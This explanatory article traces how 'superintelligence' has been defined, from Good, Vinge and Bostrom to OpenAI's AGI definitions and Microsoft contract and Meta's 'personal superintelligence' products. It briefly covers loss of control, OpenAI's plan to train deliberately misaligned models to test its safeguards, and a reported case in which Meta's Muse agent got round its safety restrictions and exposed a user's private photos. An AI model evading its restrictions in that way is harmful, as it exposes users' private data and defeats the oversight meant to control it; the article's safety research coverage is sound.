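# What "superintelligence" means: the original definition, the versions used by AI developers and governments, and the effects of redefining it as product value

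## What the word meant before companies adopted it

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and kept it, with some changes, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Most discussion concerns machines, and many writers call the machine version artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Since 2023 AI companies have made superintelligence a corporate goal, and some have changed its meaning. In April 2026 Microsoft's AI chief described it as models "delivering product value" for enterprises, and in September 2026 a US executive order applied the term to all artificial intelligence. Before companies adopted the word, it was used mainly in an argument about what would happen once machines had matched human intelligence.

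### The ultraintelligent machine

The argument is older than Bostrom's definition. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines, once they had started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Luke Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. He writes that in 1959 the British statistician I. J. Good first described a way in which machine intelligence might grow very quickly. The best-known version is in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

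Good reasoned from this definition that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Safety researchers now use "loss of control" for the case where that condition fails and people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.) Good was still eager to see the machine built, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century.

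This process, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. To start it, a machine has to beat people only at designing AI, which is much less than Good's definition requires. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describe a path from such a machine to systems whose abilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

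Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But if improvements become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, each generation gains less than the one before and the process levels off. In the 1998 article, Bostrom gave some reasons to expect fast progress anyway. Even without better software, a human-level AI would think twice as fast each time hardware speed doubled, which then took about eighteen months. A thousandfold speed-up would need ten doublings, or fifteen years. Bostrom also expected AIs to help build better AIs, which would shorten the wait. He pointed out that an AI that had mastered a field could pass on its program or trained connection weights to others without repeating the training, which a human expert cannot do for a student.

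By 1993 the idea had reached a wider public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge quoted Good's passage but objected that Good had not followed it through, because such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from a stand-alone computer, but also from large networks that "wake up", from people joined so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or from biologists improving the human brain itself.

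Vinge already used the word "superintelligence" in the paper, without formally defining it. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than extra speed. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would lead to better guesses about the future.

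### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's 1998 article properly defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every field, and it listed social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. It could be made of anything, such as a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition excluded companies and the scientific community. Bostrom wrote that although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain, such as holding a real-time conversation.

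Bostrom's book defines superintelligence in two ways. He first tentatively defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Thirty pages later, at the start of the chapter on the concept, he describes superintelligences as intellects that "greatly outperform" the best human minds of today in "many very general cognitive domains". The short definition in common use combines the stricter requirement from each passage, taking "virtually all" fields from the first and "the best" human minds from the second.

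Bostrom then splits the concept into speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

**Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do nearly a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

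**Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with present-day technology and a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such people alive at once.

**Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. It would surpass people in intelligence by at least as much as people surpass chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and whales. Chimpanzees and dolphins cannot match human reasoning even after intensive training. Computing power does not explain the gap, since elephants and whales probably have more of it than people do.

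A collective superintelligence must outperform every existing organisation as well as every individual. In 1998 Bostrom ruled out companies because they were not intellects. In 2014 he treats firms, countries and even humankind as collective intelligences, but rules them out because they fall far short of the threshold. He ties that threshold to the early twenty-first century. By Pleistocene standards, present-day humanity might come close to qualifying, because world population has grown at least a thousandfold since then.

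In the comments on *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a participant in an online reading group objected to Bostrom's MegaEarth example. The commenter argued that there may be a thousand or ten thousand times as many composers today as in the eighteenth century, most of them better trained, yet the world does not have a thousand Mozarts. The commenter had also counted significant advances on four different lists and found that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science organises and recognises its work, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Forum comments are weak evidence and the counts fit both explanations, but under either one a million times as many people would produce far less than a million times as much. This weakens the example more than the definition, because Bostrom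 defines superintelligence by performance, not headcount. If easy discoveries do run out, the problem is more serious for Good's argument, because his intelligence explosion needs a steady supply of improvements.

Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could in time build the others, but they differ in what they could do directly. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must come one after another, and numbers help with work that divides into parts. Some problems may be solvable only by a mind of higher quality. Bostrom's example is that an office building full of hack writers might never produce a novel as good as *In Search of Lost Time*.

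### What falls outside the definition

A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and a chess program beats everyone at chess, but neither is a superintelligence, because the definition requires superiority across many fields. Bostrom gives the chess program Deep Fritz as an example that does not qualify. He allows the word for a single field if the speaker states the restriction. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best human engineers but might do nothing else well. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) said in a lecture at Gresham College in London that without the phrase "many domains", the definition would include machines that have existed for decades.

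Bostrom also deliberately leaves consciousness out of the definition. He accepts that whether a superintelligence has experiences might matter greatly for moral questions, but he is studying what would lead to such a system and what effects it would have, and for that he needs to know only what it can do.

Bostrom's definition does not require good goals or good judgement. He seems to have changed his mind about wisdom, since his 1998 article lists "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. In the book he describes wisdom as getting the important things approximately right. He imagines an organisation that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, yet neglects the risk of catastrophe and collapses after a short burst of growth. If its abilities were great enough, it would still be a collective superintelligence. He warns against including every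 admirable quality in the concept of intelligence, because a system can be powerful without being good or wise.

The definition also doesn't require a system to be useful to anyone. In 1998 Bostrom expected "enormous economic payoffs" at every step towards superintelligence and thought they would drive companies to keep going, alongside military motives. But he treated profit as a reason to build superintelligence, not as a criterion for it. A system that earned nothing, or that nobody could safely use, could still meet the definition, while a very profitable program that was no better than a competent employee would not.

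### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

The closest term to superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Bostrom describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Magnus Vinding uses a stricter definition in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book on intelligence, where the machine must be able to perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human.

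AGI and superintelligence are both broad, but they differ in how well the system performs compared with people. A general system that does most things about as well as a typical office worker is AGI on the looser definitions but far from superintelligence. The gap is much smaller on Vinding's version. Nobody is at once the best chemist, lawyer and novelist, so a machine that equalled the best person at every task would already be more capable overall than anyone alive. It would still fall short of Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be far better than the best people in nearly every field.

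Researchers have treated the move from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence as a separate event and estimated its timing separately. In surveys that Bostrom reports, respondents overall gave a 10% chance that it would happen within two years of reaching human level and a 75% chance that it would happen within thirty. A group of leading AI researchers gave 5% and 50%. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and possibly biased, and that opinions on the subject are unreliable anyway. He expected a faster transition than the respondents did.

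### Four questions for any definition

Good, Bostrom and Vinding each define superintelligence by a system's performance relative to people. Four questions show how their definitions differ: who the system is compared with, in how many fields, by what margin, and whether the definition measures ability or a commercial result.

| | Compared with | Fields | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
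| Good, 1965 | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | Ability |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Ability |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, or the best current human minds; for the collective form, any existing system | Virtually all domains of interest, or many very general ones | "Greatly" | Ability |
| Vinding, on AGI | Any human | Any cognitive task | None: "at least as well" | Ability |

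All four are capability definitions, which describe what a system can do compared with people. The last column contains no product-value definitions, which describe what a system is worth to its customers or to the company that sells it.

The margin column shows the main weakness of the original concept, which is that "far", "much" and "greatly" are not quantified. Bostrom comes closest to a number for speed superintelligence, which he describes as several orders of magnitude faster than a human mind, but he leaves readers to interpret even that sensibly. For quality superintelligence, the hardest form to measure, he offers only an analogy with animals. He admits that the general definition is "still quite vague", which is partly why he divides superintelligence into three forms.

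The definition is equally vague about breadth. "Virtually all" allows some exceptions without specifying how many, and "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest counts. Bostrom also gives no test for whether a system qualifies. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published a mathematical measure of intelligence in 2007, but Bostrom's definition does not depend on it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from the effective altruism community, treats the thin account of what intelligence is as the biggest problem with the overall argument of Bostrom's book.

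The early writers had little need for a precise threshold because they were asking what would follow if a machine were far beyond everyone. The threshold matters when classifying a real system close to it. Suppose an AI far outperforms every living mathematician, programmer and chemist but handles people clumsily and makes poor long-term plans. It probably fails the 1998 definition, which lists social skills and general wisdom among the fields. It could meet the looser of the two 2014 versions if three sciences count as "many very general cognitive domains", but Bostrom gives no rule for deciding whether they do.

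## OpenAI: from "economically valuable work" to superintelligence

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, originally aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and does not use the word "superintelligence". In 2023 the company began writing about systems far beyond AGI, and by June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing it as a superintelligence research company "before anything else". In the meantime, OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its biggest investors, had signed contracts whose terms would change when AGI arrived. One reportedly linked AGI to about $100 billion in profit.

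### The Charter

In the Charter's definition of AGI, "economically valuable" determines which tasks count. A machine that outperformed people at most paid jobs would be AGI even if OpenAI gave it away. The definition is therefore about capability, though it covers a narrower range than Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest". A system could qualify even if it were bad at everything people do without pay, such as raising their own children.

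Much of the wording is vague. "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best in each trade. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and the choice matters for a system that can do any office job but can't repair a pipe. "Outperform" has no specified margin. Unlike Bostrom's definition, OpenAI's requires autonomy, so a program that beat every accountant only while an accountant guided it would not count.

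In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise depends on the definition of AGI, because OpenAI would need a settled view of what AGI is to judge whether a rival was that close. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, compared the Charter with an archived copy and found that its wording had not changed since at least March 2019.

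### Superintelligence as a level above AGI

In May 2023 Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They described superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

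Because this description defines superintelligence relative to AGI, anyone who weakens the definition of AGI also weakens the definition of superintelligence. The ten-year picture is also more modest than Bostrom's definition, since it compares AI with experts rather than the best human minds, and in "most domains" rather than "virtually all". A system that only equalled one large corporation would not be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense either, though Altman and his co-founders may have meant the corporation as an illustration, not a threshold.

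They needed some threshold, though, because their policy proposals depended on it. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability could grow each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and restrict how developers release their systems. They thought companies and open-source projects below that level should be free to work without licences or audits. The founders warned that applying similar standards to much weaker systems would "water down" the focus on the dangerous ones. That argument works only if "superintelligence" refers to a small group of systems.

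Two months later Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), announced a new team in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its job was to learn how to control AI systems "much smarter than us". They explained in a footnote that they chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" "to stress a much higher capability level". They didn't know how fast AI would develop, so they preferred to prepare for the harder case.

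OpenAI's alignment techniques at the time included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the model for the ones they prefer. This works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike argued that people could not reliably supervise a system much smarter than themselves, so the existing techniques would fail. They thought such a system could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. Their argument would not apply to a very profitable system that was no smarter than the people checking its work.

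Their plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would first develop a way for AI systems to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge unaided. It would then search the resulting model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over that period.

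OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it and within days of Sutskever's and Leike's departures. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips. One of them told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble began, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

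Altman and Brockman replied to Leike by describing the company's approach to safety, which, by Kahn's account, put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. That may be a sensible way to make current products safer, but it does not solve the problem in the 2023 announcement, because a test is only useful if people can judge the results. Kahn also described superintelligence as an AI smarter than all humans combined, a far more demanding definition than OpenAI had used in either of its 2023 texts. Within a year of the announcement, the company and a journalist covering it were using the word to mean different things.

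### Altman's essays

About seven months after OpenAI closed the team, Altman made superintelligence the company's next aim. In December 2024, according to TIME, he had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less". He expected "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. The next month, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

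Altman didn't define the true sense of superintelligence. He came closest when he wrote that "superintelligent tools" could speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people can manage on their own. This suggests that he defines it by capability, mainly in science, and by a large margin over unaided people. He also set superintelligence apart from OpenAI's existing business, writing "We love our current products, but we are here for the glorious future." His use of "tools" separates him from Vinge, who did not expect a superhuman machine to be anyone's tool.

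In a February 2025 post, *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) admitted that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and said that OpenAI generally meant a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This is an easier test than the Charter's, which requires a system to be autonomous and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In a footnote, he said that he did not intend to alter or interpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. So OpenAI was using AGI in at least two ways, one for the public and one for its contract.

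In June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. In support, he said that OpenAI had recently built systems smarter than people in many ways, and that scientists were using AI tools to do AI research faster. He called this faster research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while accepting that it was different from a system rewriting its own code without help.

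He also wrote that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived, and pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who relied on it every day. The number of users measures reach and is little evidence of intellect, since hundreds of millions of people also rely on telephone networks and search engines.

It is hard to tell from these essays whether Altman had lowered his threshold for superintelligence, because he never stated one. AI models had improved a lot since 2023, so he could have kept the same threshold and believed that it was nearer.

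His policy advice did change. In 2023 he called for an international inspectorate, but *The Gentle Singularity* does not mention one. It recommends solving the alignment problem first and then making superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated" in the hands of any person, company or country. Some of his views stayed the same, including that society should set broad limits on AI and that users should have a lot of freedom within them.

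The Decoder, a German technology news site, reported that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. A few months later he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a more specific goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came and would not try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. An automated researcher is a much narrower target than Bostrom's superintelligence, although it might be enough to set off Good's intelligence explosion. OpenAI still used the older term when it introduced its tenth-anniversary essay, *Ten years* (2025), describing its path as one "toward AGI that benefits all of humanity".

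### The statements of 2026

At an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Altman described superintelligence in two ways. He said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them, and that a superintelligence would eventually run a major company better than any chief executive.

The data-centre comparison measures total intellectual capacity. If a company ran ten billion copies of a program exactly as able as an average adult, and each copy counted as one person, most of the world's intellectual capacity would be in data centres, though no copy would be cleverer than an ordinary person. The copies might form a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but only if they worked together well enough to far outperform every existing organisation.

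The comparison with chief executives is closer to the original meaning because it compares the machine with the best people. It covers only one job, but running a large company takes many skills, including judgement, persuasion and long-term planning, so a system that did it better than anyone alive would be hard to dismiss as a narrow program like a chess engine. Still, a system only slightly better than the best executive would satisfy Altman's description, while Bostrom's definition requires a large advantage.

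In April Altman published a new set of principles for the company. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) presented them as a shift in emphasis from AGI to questions of power. OpenAI wrote in them that it expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The fifth principle, adaptability, commits the company to updating its positions as it learns more. The 2018 Charter, with its original definition of AGI, was still on OpenAI's website in June.

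In July 2026 Altman said "we are now, like, in the singularity". Vinge used the word for the great change that would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. Altman had written a year earlier that the singularity "happens bit by bit", so in his sense of the word people can be in it before anyone has built a superintelligence. His remark describes a period of rapid change, and no test of a particular system could confirm or refute it.

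### How $100 billion entered the Microsoft contract

Altman could change his public wording whenever he liked, but the terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the arrival of AGI financial consequences. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and supplied computing infrastructure in return for access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

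The clause protected OpenAI's mission by preventing any investor from owning the most important technology the company ever made. It also gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI, which would free it from its biggest partner, and gave Microsoft an incentive to dispute the declaration. In 2023 the finance columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, joked that OpenAI might build a benign superintelligence, pay its investors the capped return they had agreed to, and go on to solve all of humanity's problems, so that nobody would need Microsoft products any more.

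The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract with this much at stake. In December 2024 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted a more concrete test the year before. According to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, the company would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarised the same report, added that the agreement also required the systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, in addition to meeting the profit condition.

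The $100 billion figure was the sum of the caps OpenAI had placed on its early investors' earnings, and did not come from any theory of intelligence. It ensured that Microsoft would not lose access before OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay those investors in full. The Decoder noted that this could take many years, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

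In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement named no panel members and gave no definition for them to apply. Verification would have these effects:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, although the two companies agreed to spread the payments over a longer period.
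- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 in any case.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would end, as would the exclusive position of Azure, its cloud service, as the place where developers connect to OpenAI's models.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.

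Under these terms, a declaration of AGI would have smaller consequences than in 2019, because Microsoft would no longer lose access to the models. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, soon used that right to start a superintelligence effort at the company.

The definition was still not public. On February 27, 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) assured the public in a joint statement that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining it were unchanged.

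Two months later they renegotiated again. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though they will normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

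The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it the same way. The companies have not published the contract, but that reading fits the known terms. The payments now end on a date or at a cap, so nobody needs to decide whether AGI has arrived.

### When profit and ability come apart

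A test of profit and a test of ability can give opposite results for the same system. For example, a program that handles customer-service calls extremely well and can do nothing else might be sold to ten million businesses for $5,000 a year each. If running it cost half of that, the developer would make a profit of $25 billion a year and reach $100 billion in four years. By a pure profit test this program would be AGI, although it could not write a contract, plan a building or teach a class.

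Suppose a system outperforms people at most paid work, including all of those tasks, but three rivals release equally good systems within months and competition pushes prices down to cost. The developer sells $300 billion of services a year and spends $300 billion providing them. Its system meets the Charter's definition, but the developer makes no profit and has little ability to make one, because rivals would undercut any price increase.

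If the contract required both profit and ability, as The Decoder reported, the customer-service program would fail because it isn't general, and the general system would fail because it earns nothing. The profit requirement could therefore only delay the official arrival of AGI. This protected Microsoft, whose rights depended on AGI not having arrived.

Altman's own forecasts make an unprofitable general system quite plausible. In *Three Observations* he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expected the cost of intelligence to end up close to that of electricity. A company that achieved his goal of cheap, widely available superintelligence could find it hard to earn $100 billion from it.

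*Three Observations* also gives a reason why money is a distorted measure of ability, even when both are rising. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which would mean that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He also wrote that the economic value of equal steps in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If both claims hold, a company's income could multiply many times over while its models improved by only a step or two, and anyone who judged intelligence by income would greatly overestimate the improvement.

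### Why a contract might still use money

The companies had good reasons to want a number. In a court case, expert witnesses would disagree about what it means for a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas profit appears in audited accounts. Payment is also harder to fake than a test score. Developers can tune a model to do well on a known test, but a customer who pays for work year after year has a reason to check it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, raised a similar worry in February 2025, when he dismissed the idea of companies declaring for themselves that they had reached an AGI milestone as "benchmark hacking".

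This argument is reasonable when the purpose is to divide money between two companies, but it would have been stronger if the reported test had counted actual profits. The reported wording was "ability to generate" profits, so a court would have to forecast what a system could earn instead of looking up what a company had earned, and it would again need expert witnesses.

The argument also favours measuring economic output over profit. Output is the work that AI systems do, whoever makes money from it. In the example of the general system with three rivals, profit is zero but output is enormous, so a test based on output would detect what had happened. OpenAI's founders used output in 2023 when they imagined systems doing as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. Output still depends on how many copies are running and how willing businesses are to use them, so it can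 miss a very capable system that few people have adopted. But it tracks ability more closely than one company's profits do.

OpenAI and Microsoft eventually chose a set of dates and a cap, which a court could apply even more easily. This took the argument over AGI out of the contract without settling what AGI is. OpenAI no longer had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft lost its reason to deny it.

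### The four questions

OpenAI's main definitions and descriptions can now go through the same questions as the older ones.

| | Compared with | Fields | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018, on AGI | Humans, without saying which | Most economically valuable work | None: "outperform" | Ability |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, 2023 | AGI; in the ten-year picture, experts and one large corporation | Most domains | "Dramatically more capable" | Ability, illustrated by output |
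| *Introducing Superalignment*, 2023 | Humans | Not stated | "Much smarter" | Ability |
| Microsoft contract, as reported in 2024, on AGI | Humans | Most commercially valuable work | None: "outperform" | Ability, plus about $100 billion in potential profit |
| *Three Observations*, 2025, on AGI | Humans | Many fields | None: "at human level" | Ability |
| *The Gentle Singularity*, 2025 | People, including any human who has ever lived | "Many ways" | Not stated | Ability and number of users |
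| Delhi, 2026 | Any chief executive; the world's total intellectual capacity | Running a company; all thinking | "Better"; more than half | Ability; total quantity |

Only the contract made earning money a condition, and only for AGI. None of OpenAI's descriptions of superintelligence requires a system to earn anything. But the company did loosen its public definition of AGI between 2018 and 2025, which also affects superintelligence because the 2023 description places it "dramatically" above AGI. If AGI means matching people in many fields, as Altman wrote in 2025, a system that beats most experts in most fields is well beyond AGI and has a fair claim to be superintelligent. Under the Charter's definition, a system must beat people at most paid work to count as AGI, so the same system may have only just reached it.

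## Meta: "personal superintelligence"

Meta changed the meaning of "superintelligence" by adding the word "personal". Since June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", meaning a very capable assistant that serves each person's own goals. He has also defined superintelligence on its own, as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". In November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, used the word in a sense close to Bostrom's and warned that people might not be able to control such a system.

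### The lab and the letter

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff on June 30, 2025, which Fortune (2025) published. The division combined Meta's Llama teams, AI product teams and research group FAIR with a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang, a co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, became chief AI officer and led the division with Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" but did not define it. He argued that Meta was well placed to deliver superintelligence because the company could pay for more computing power than smaller labs, knew how to build products for billions of people and led the market in AI glasses.

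A month later, Zuckerberg explained the idea publicly in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated July 30, 2025. He promised everyone a superintelligence that would know them deeply and that "helps you achieve your goals", create things, be a better friend and become the person you want to be. He predicted that glasses that see and hear what their wearers see and hear would become people's main computers.

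Zuckerberg contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". The first phrase resembles "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter. He also wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open source.

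### "In every way"

The letter contains no definition of superintelligence, but Zuckerberg defined it for investors that afternoon as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). This is broader than Bostrom's definition because "every way" allows no exceptions, unlike "virtually all domains". But it requires a smaller margin, since a system slightly better than people at everything would qualify. Zuckerberg did not say whether "human intelligence" meant that of a typical person or the best in each field.

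He told the investors that a system "fundamentally smarter than people" could not learn only from people and would need a way to improve itself. As an early sign of this, he said Meta's teams had used Llama 4 to build agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm, though only in low volume. He was not strict about the term, referring at one point to "really strong AI or Superintelligence or whatever you want to call it".

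An analyst asked how outsiders could tell whether Meta was on track. Zuckerberg said he would look at the quality of his staff and models, how quickly Meta's other AI systems were improving, and how much the leading models contributed to that. He said Meta would then turn the technology into products, get them to billions of people and make money from them later. None of these measures compares a machine with a person, so Meta could do well on all of them without getting close to superintelligence as it defines the term.

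The word "personal" describes whom a system serves, not how capable it is. A machine that surpassed everyone could still work for one person, but most of the letter's promises don't need such a machine. An assistant of ordinary ability that knew someone's friends, diary and ambitions could help them be a better friend. By December, Meta's description no longer mentioned capability. *AI Breakthroughs, Our Most Advanced Glasses, and More* (2025), the company's review of the year, described personal superintelligence as "a version of AI that empowers people to live more meaningful, connected lives".

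### What Meta shipped

The products in the same review were a Meta AI assistant app, a feed of AI-made videos called Vibes, and glasses with a built-in display that the wearer controls with a wristband. Meta did not call any of them a superintelligence. The new division released its first model in April 2026. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), had the subtitle "Scaling Towards Personal Superintelligence".

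The main product, Muse, followed in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and a second agent must approve anything it sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Wang called it an early but big step towards personal superintelligence. Later that month, Zuckerberg said the goal was "now within reach" and that he expected Muse to become the personal superintelligence of billions of people, according to NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026).

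Meta's staff had mixed experiences with Muse just before the launch, according to BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*, which retells Reuters' reporting. One employee praised its help during a three-week honeymoon. Another asked it to watch websites for tickets and found that it stopped refreshing the page after about fifteen minutes. In one case, Muse reportedly got round its safety restrictions and exposed a user's private photos. A few internal posts can't show how often Muse fails, but a system that surpassed people in every way would not fail like this.

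Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people had activated Muse and a quarter of them used it daily. Meta planned to keep a free version, charge for advanced features and take a fee from merchants. Zuckerberg now described personal superintelligence as a highly capable personal agent that understands its user's goals.

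In October Meta also released two stronger models, which its *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) calls a "major step toward personal superintelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*, Muse Wonder Full scored 59.1 on a "Personal Superintelligence Index", ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 55.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 54.5. The index ranks AI models against each other, so a model could lead it and still be worse than a competent human assistant.

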